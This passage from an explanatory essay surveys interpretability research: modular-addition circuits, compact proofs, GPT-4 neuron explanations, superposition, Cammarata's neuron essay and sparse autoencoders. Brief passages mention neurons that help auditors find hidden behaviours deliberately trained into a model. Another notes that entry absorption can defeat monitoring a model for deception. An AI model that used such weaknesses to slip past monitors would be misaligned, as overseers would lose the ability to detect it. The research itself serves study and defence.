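where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. Each neuron has its own value of φ, and the contribution it makes to the logit is the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. Together, the neurons approximate the integral in the way that students learn to approximate an area with rectangles. In one network the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent.

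In that network as a whole, the clock formula fitted the logits better than the pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86. Most neurons carried a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which raised the score of the right answer in the cases where the pizza method is weak. Of 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, 100 had the expected matching frequencies in every neuron, so the account does not hold for all of them.

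### From explanation to proof

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It used transformers with one attention head and no feedforward block. The head pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

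The proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Where the explanation leaves a detail unspecified, the proof must assume the worst case. The results below are averages over 151 trained networks.

| Basis of the proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treating the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
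| Using the fuller explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Using the explanation made the proof far shorter but the guarantee weaker. Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely, which supports using proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs for this purpose because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. However, a weak guarantee can also come from a clumsy proof. Leaving out one technique for combining terms lowered the guarantee for the same networks from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

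The main obstacle was that small errors add up. Approximating one matrix may introduce little error, but when several approximate matrices are multiplied, a proof has to allow for all their errors pointing in the worst direction. In the real network the errors largely cancel out, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists of why they do.

Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. Their integral was accurate to within 5 percent, but without running every input they could prove only an upper bound on the error of 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. This guarantee is better than none, but much weaker than an engineer would want for a medical device.

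### Why it worked here

The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check every claim about it on all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts. Gross and colleagues tried lists of other lengths, but used four numbers in their main experiments because that was the longest list for which they could feasibly run every input.

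Modular addition was also easier to analyze because the relevant mathematics was already known. Once the researchers noticed that activations rose and fell periodically, the Fourier transform was the obvious tool, and they could use trigonometric identities to work out what to look for next. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows in advance which quantities it should be computing. A language model also uses the same components for many tasks, whereas the addition network performed only one task.

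Training also made the network easier to understand, because weight decay over thousands of epochs removed most of what was not part of the algorithm. A language model cannot become as tidy, because much of its knowledge, such as the Colosseum being in Rome, follows no rule and has to be memorised. The addition network was also unusually simple, with one layer and no normalisation. In the two-layer versions, which Nanda and colleagues studied less closely, the cosine formula explained 84 to 92 percent of the variance in the logits.

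Even under these conditions, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues thought larger models would require automated methods. They were unsure whether people could ever understand most of what a large model does. They thought researchers were more likely to recover parts of its mechanism, using small networks as a guide to what to look for.

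## Using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI published one such automated method in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short English explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, far too many for people to examine by hand. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea, argued in 2026 that he and much of the field had misread the evidence about what neurons do.

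### Scoring an explanation by simulation

The method has three steps, which the researchers repeated for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some passages without the activations, and guesses the activation on each token. This step simulates the neuron.
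3. A program compares the guesses with the real activations and computes a score.

The score is a correlation coefficient. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the text has five tokens:

| | We | met | on | Tuesday | night |
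|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The products of the deviations are 4, 4, 4, 32 and −4, which add up to 40. The squared deviations add up to 32 for the real activations and 80 for the simulated ones, so the score is 40/√(32 × 80), or 0.79. The explanation loses points because it does not mention that the neuron also responds to "night". If GPT-4 had guessed 8 for "Tuesday" and 2 for "night", the score would have been 0.92.

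A perfect match scores 1, and guesses unrelated to the real activations score about 0. The score depends only on the pattern of the guesses, so guessing 1 instead of 10 for "Tuesday" would also have scored 0.79. A score of 0.8 means the guesses account for 64 percent (0.8²) of the variance in the real activations.

The procedure is a form of forward simulation in which GPT-4 replaces the human participant and predicts a neuron's activation instead of the network's output. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), each score was based on ten excerpts from GPT-2's training data, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

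### What GPT-4 managed to explain

The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of all the neurons. According to OpenAI, most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

The low scores were partly due to GPT-4's explanations, since people wrote better ones. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. More capable explainer models also scored higher on average. However, the technique worked poorly on models larger than GPT-2 XL, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

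OpenAI listed several limitations. No short explanation will fit a neuron that represents many distinct concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word. The explanations also describe which text activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Because an explanation describes only a correlation, even a high-scoring one could fail on text unlike what GPT-4 saw.

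### Checking the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. Precision was the share of these that activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. Recall was the share of these passages that the explanation covered.

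Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. So the neurons did not respond to about a third of the words their explanations covered, and the explanations did not cover about half of what did activate the neurons. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia. One explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

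Huang and colleagues show how such an explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but the explanation is "2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers, but this lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.05 percent.

The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as a response, however weak. OpenAI had claimed only that the best explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activations, so some of the missing recall may come from weak activations that matter little. Weak activations do not explain the low precision, though, because a neuron described as responding to days of the week should respond to "Thursday".

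Some explanations are also too vague to test fairly. Huang and colleagues ask whether the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. More than 30 percent of all explanations contain the phrase "related to", and one is "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be Italian food, pizza ingredients or both.

### Swapping activations between prompts

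An explanation could correctly describe a neuron's activations even if the model didn't use them. Huang and colleagues checked for this with a form of activation patching. They ran prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the activations of selected neurons with their activations from a prompt about another country. If the selected neurons carry the information about location, the model should name the other country's capital. Other tasks involved converting miles to kilometres, comparing years and changing the tense of a verb.

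The researchers selected neurons in three ways: by the scores of GPT-4's explanations for the concept, at random, and by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts. In most tasks, the neurons picked out by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. They had more effect only for numbers, and even then much less than the neurons whose activations tracked the concept.

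The third group had an advantage because the researchers used the test prompts to choose it. But its success shows that GPT-4's selection did not fail only because backup components took over. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80 percent of the effect. That is still more than a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. They suspected that single neurons were the wrong things to explain.

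### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many researchers already had that suspicion because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described how it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed to have such neurons too. In one small model, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

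The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more learned features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". If the activations of the two neurons are treated as coordinates in a plane, the five concepts can be represented by directions 72 degrees apart. A later layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the concept's direction and adding the products.

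| Concepts present | Dog | Apple | Heart | River | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the later layer discards values below 0.5, it correctly detects "dog" in the first case. In the second case, the two concepts interfere, and the layer detects "apple". The arrangement is still useful if dogs and hearts rarely occur together. Suppose the "dog" direction coincides with the first neuron, so that the "dog" column gives the neuron's activation. An apple or a violin alone also produces a value of 0.31 in that column, so the neuron is active for dogs, apples and violins and looks polysemantic.

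*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes superposition as a trade-off between the number of features a network can represent and the errors that interference causes. In toy models, the most common and important features get their own neurons, while the many rare features share neurons. The study also found both kinds of neuron in full-scale language models. One responded only to French, while another responded to six unrelated phrases.

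If superposition is common, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features, as long as they rarely occur together. No short explanation can cover such a combination. Researchers therefore began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

### The V-shape neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake. He had looked at the example images for the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times. When he finally spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, he concluded that it was a V shape (quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*).

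A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to fox faces but not to a dobermann's. These cases support Cammarata's reading better than the cats and cars do, because someone who thought the neuron detected only cats and cars would not have predicted them.

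He also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector appeared to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons. In 2020 he and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His alternative explanation is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one feature during training and later comes to respond to related ones as well. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily mistake this for an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, but the addresses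 and the Bengali also contained "pr" words.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neurons for unrelated things. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range, with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. The small versions instead had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network.

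This seems to conflict with the results of Zimmermann and colleagues, whose participants found none of the newer image networks easier to interpret than the original. But Zimmermann's team did not test Cammarata's retrained versions, so both findings could be right.

### What the 1.7 and 90 percent count

The most widely repeated numbers from the essay are 1.7 percent, the share of neurons that the OpenAI project could interpret in 2023, and 90 percent, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Hindustan Times reports a third figure, from a new audit of GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools.

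| Share | Model | What was counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Interpretable by the project's "most generous measure" |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

A neuron pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. A neuron that represents one thing when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative counts as two poles with one meaning each, whereas a count of whole neurons might record it as having two meanings. In the same audit, another 7 percent of poles had two related meanings, and Cammarata and his colleagues did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

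The 1.7 percent corresponds to about 5,200 neurons, three times as many as Huang and colleagues counted with explanations scoring 0.8 or more, so it must rest on a looser criterion. The model, the tools, the unit and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7 percent and 90 percent figures, so the increase is not a like-for-like improvement, as thezvi points out.

The increase from 1.7 to 70 percent is more informative because the model is the same. Most of the neurons that GPT-4 could not explain in 2023 were apparently not impossible to explain. Sampling 500 neurons gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. It is harder to tell how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from a more lenient definition, since a neuron can have one main meaning even if its explanation does not predict the activations well.

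Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how the auditor treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, the strongest activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* concern the ship, while its weak ones also cover other voyages and steam engines. He thinks the exact number matters little, and he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

### Objections and a revision

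Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The essay is open to this objection because, in a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata proposes treating a neuron's two or three meanings as a group that belongs together. An ingenious observer can find something in common between almost any two things, so a shared meaning is convincing only if it predicts new cases, as the V shape seems to.

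Nanda's other worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that looks harmless could play a part in something dangerous when it is active together with others. He also wants explanations of how neurons connect. In the addition network, for example, knowing that a neuron follows a wave of a certain frequency is not enough to tell whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

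An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was much more enthusiastic, writing that the essay might go down as a major moment in scientific history. But thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that most of the excitement came from people outside interpretability research, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 study, thought the essay was fine.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, a news aggregator, the new version clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. The original made the stronger claim that it is not a cat-and-car neuron at all. If the neuron detected only V shapes, a plain V should activate it as strongly as a cat's face with the same outline. If it also detects cats and cars, the old description of it as a cat-and-car neuron was incomplete but not wrong.

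Goodfire also has a commercial interest here, because its business depends on the belief that people can understand neural networks. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November, OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell its technology to several AI developers. The two companies then agreed that Goodfire researchers would work inside OpenAI and monitor its models during training. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. None of this makes the essay wrong, and Cammarata calls it an informal research essay and a working hypothesis.

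### The technical paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of the model in the essay's headline figure. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feedforward neurons for each token. They argue that a neuron's strong activations matter most and are also the easiest to describe. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the expert blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

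Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it share a meaning. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was far more important than the rest. This is a more careful claim than "90 percent have one main job", and they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

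AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, much as GPT-4 had in 2023, but the agents could also run experiments. In one test, a model used a description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time. This test may share a weakness with OpenAI's score, because random text is unlikely to include similar words that don't activate the neuron, such as "2001" for a neuron that responds only to "2000".

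Two other tests are harder to pass. The agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers also disabled neurons, and substituting activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is an advance, since Huang and colleagues had found almost no causal value in GPT-4's explanations, but it applies only where the neurons are strongly active. Nanda's concern about completeness remains, because an average rise in loss of 2.9 percent does not show which abilities depend on the weak activations.

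Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) added evidence from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had invested $1 million in Goodfire the year before. They examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raised the score for "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of the text that activated this neuron did not mention the name. OpenAI had warned about this kind of failure in 2023.

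In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron that contributes one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would not count toward that 1 percent, although most people would call it polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes attempts to use neurons for practical safety work. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add to the output generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

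## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into readable parts

By 2023 many interpretability researchers were looking for a better unit of study than the single neuron. If superposition was common, they had to find the directions of the learned features without knowing beforehand what the features were.

Two groups published almost the same solution that autumn. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described it in September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a longer study from the AI developer Anthropic, on 4 October. Both groups trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

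Anthropic's researchers had first tried to avoid the problem by training networks in which very few neurons are active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token (A, B, C or D). If the neuron switches on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 (about 0.82). If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2 (about 0.69), so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the network as it was and tried to separate the meanings afterwards.

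### Encoder, decoder and loss

The autoencoder receives an activation vector x. Its encoder computes one activation for each of the n entries in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The product eᵢ · x measures how well x matches a learned pattern eᵢ. The constant bᵢ can act as a threshold, so that weak matches give zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the entries:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

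Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and c is a constant vector. Cunningham and colleagues left out c and used the same vector for eᵢ and dᵢ, on the reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also be the one that defines it. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. It makes the dictionary keep the information in x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the entries' activations towards zero, so that only a few are active for any given token. λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

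Researchers usually call the entries features. In doing so, they assume part of what they have to show, because the loss doesn't measure whether an entry means anything to a person or whether the network uses it.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three learned features, along unit directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, or (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in coordinates. Suppose also that the autoencoder has found exactly these directions, and that its encoder projects x onto each of them and keeps the positive results.

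| Features present | Activation vector | Encoder output | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second, at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | Exact |
| The first and second, at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Half the true size |
| All three, at strength 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Exact, but empty |

In the first row, the other two projections are both −1, and the encoder sets them to zero. In the second row, each feature has a projection of −0.5 on the other's direction, so each reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the third, the three vectors cancel, so the layer has lost the information and no encoder could recover it. The method therefore needs few features to be active at once, and so does superposition in the network itself. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can overlap far less than these three do, so more features can be active together.

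The penalty also selects between descriptions that reconstruct a vector equally well. Because the three directions add up to zero, (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) both reconstruct the vector in the first row perfectly. Their activations add up to 2 and 5, so the penalty selects (0, 2, 0), the simpler description.

The sparsity penalty also makes activations too small. If f is the activation of the second entry in the first row, training minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder learns an activation of 1.9 instead of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs avoid it. One of them, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

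### One layer, 4,096 entries

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feedforward block. They described the model as perhaps the simplest language model they profoundly didn't understand. They recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens and used them to train dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 entries.

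Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then rated entries and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 samples, which ranged from weak to strong activation. Each sample contained texts that activated one entry or neuron to a similar degree. The median sample from the dictionary scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not guess what it represented.

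Including weak activations makes this a better test than looking only at top examples, where polysemantic neurons often appear to have one meaning. However, the ratings came from one person, who had helped develop the method. The entries also did better than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude read an explanation of each entry or neuron and judged which tokens that entry or neuron made more likely to come next. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for entries and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

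Cunningham and colleagues worked on the multi-layer Pythia models and scored their entries with OpenAI's simulation method. On average, the entries scored far better than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical techniques, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The individual scores were also modest. The first five entries in one layer all scored well below the 0.8 that OpenAI had treated as a good explanation. They included "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" at 0.55, legal terms at 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" at −0.11, which is worse than an unrelated guess.

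### The Arabic-script entry

One of the 4,096 entries was active on text in Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues picked it partly because a program can recognise Arabic characters, which makes it a favourable case. But they tested it more thoroughly than anyone had tested an explanation of a neuron in GPT-2.

Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens on which the entry was active. That share was 25 percent for the weakest activations and 98 percent for activations above 5. The entry was inactive on some Arabic text. In several examples, a different Arabic entry was active instead on the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the".

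The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens when the researchers set the entry's activation to zero. When they held the activation at its maximum and had the model continue the list "1,2,3", the model produced text that fitted the entry's description. These effects are good evidence because the autoencoder was not trained on the model's output.

No single neuron picked out Arabic script as this entry did. The neuron whose activations matched the entry best responded to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. Someone who examined the neurons one by one would have missed that the model represents Arabic script. Another autoencoder, applied to a second transformer trained from different random starting weights, found an entry whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first entry.

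To measure how much of the layer the whole dictionary covered, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction and recorded the model's loss. The loss rose 21 percent as much as it would have if they had set all the neurons to zero, so the dictionary recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5 percent. These percentages include everything the entries transmit, even if no one can interpret it. Each further percentage point probably takes many more entries than the last.

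### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model in use at the time (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream in the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

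Many entries were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. A third was active on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function.

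The researchers steered the model by fixing an entry's activation at an unusual value:

- With the bridge entry at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.
- With the code-error entry at three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a correct program. At a strongly negative value, it gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.
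- With the addition entry at five times its maximum, Claude claimed that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function computes a sum.

Setting an entry this far outside its normal range shows what it can do, which may differ from what it usually does. For a few prompts, Templeton and colleagues also removed entries that were active at their ordinary strength. One prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two entries that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Entries for the words "be" and "alone" were also strongly active but mattered less, so the most active entries aren't necessarily the important ones.

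Some entries attracted attention because they concerned deception, power-seeking or biological weapons. The researchers warned against concluding much from these entries, because representing lies is different from telling them. A model may need to represent lying to understand a novel, for example.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mainly on how often it occurred in the training text. The researchers expected to need about a billion working entries to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but 65 percent of them were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers estimated that finding all of Claude's features with the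 existing method would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

A dictionary can capture a concept without having an entry for it. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but someone who searched the dictionary for New York City would not find it.

### Probes without a dictionary

Researchers who know which property they are looking for can use an older tool called a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect that property from a network's activations. In a small comparison, Templeton and colleagues built directions from the same few examples they had used to identify dictionary entries. They couldn't interpret those directions and mostly couldn't steer with them. They left open whether the dictionary's advantage would hold in practice.

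Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one statement follows from another. The ordinary probes used the activations directly, while the dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

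Someone who tries many dictionaries and reports the best result on the test data will find one that wins by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from five ordinary methods and then from the same five plus dictionary probes. Dictionary probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

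Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionaries brought no meaningful average improvement over ordinary probes when they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer much rarer than the other, or gave up to half the examples the wrong label. They had tested small training sets because dictionaries should have an advantage there. If an entry already stands for the property, a few examples should be enough to identify it, while an ordinary probe has to learn the direction from scratch. Dictionaries often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

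Reading the entries did help the researchers find out what had gone wrong. A probe for the phrase "living room" used one entry for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Cutting the probe from eight entries to the most relevant one improved its performance on other languages. Other apparent benefits, such as finding faulty labels in a dataset, were also available from simpler methods.

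An ordinary probe has an advantage because it learns its direction from labelled examples, while the autoencoder learned its directions without labels. The autoencoder's worse performance therefore doesn't prove that its entries are meaningless. But the result with scarce data is evidence against the stronger claim that the entries are the concepts the model itself uses.

### Dictionaries for random networks

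Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps by randomising the network, and the same check can be applied to dictionaries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

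A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 entries per dictionary, then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the entry. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance.

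Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model, they found many entries for single tokens and others that made little sense, and concluded that training had created the richer structure. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found lower scores for random networks than for trained ones when the models were small, though the gap narrowed as the models grew.

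A random network can score well because it still treats a given token consistently. An autoencoder can easily find an entry that is active only on the word "nature", and "the word 'nature'" is then a correct explanation of that entry, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated an entry. In trained networks, but not in random ones, entries became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as they should if the network builds up abstract concepts. An average interpretability score misses this difference, so a high score can't show that a dictionary has captured what training produced.

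### Entries that are silent when they should be active

An entry is specific if the concept is present whenever the entry is active, and sensitive if the entry is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having a language model grade about 1,000 activations for each of four entries, and strong activations almost always fitted the description. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. They checked only that the bridge entry was active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

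The sparsity penalty can make entries less sensitive. Suppose a network represents "bird" and "penguin" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a penguin activates both. A dictionary with one entry for each direction reconstructs the vector perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, but its activation is √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a penguin entry that also carries the information "bird". The bird entry can then be active for sparrows and eagles but inactive for penguins.

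Researchers call this absorption. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues conclude that an inactive entry does not show that the information is absent. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by watching an entry for deception, because a more specialised entry may be active instead in the cases that matter most.

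Training runs with different settings can also produce different dictionaries for the same network. The smallest dictionary for Claude had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues think this happens because related features form real clusters, and a larger dictionary splits a cluster that a small one summarises in a single entry. They may be right, but then no dictionary size is obviously the one at which the entries are the network's own features.

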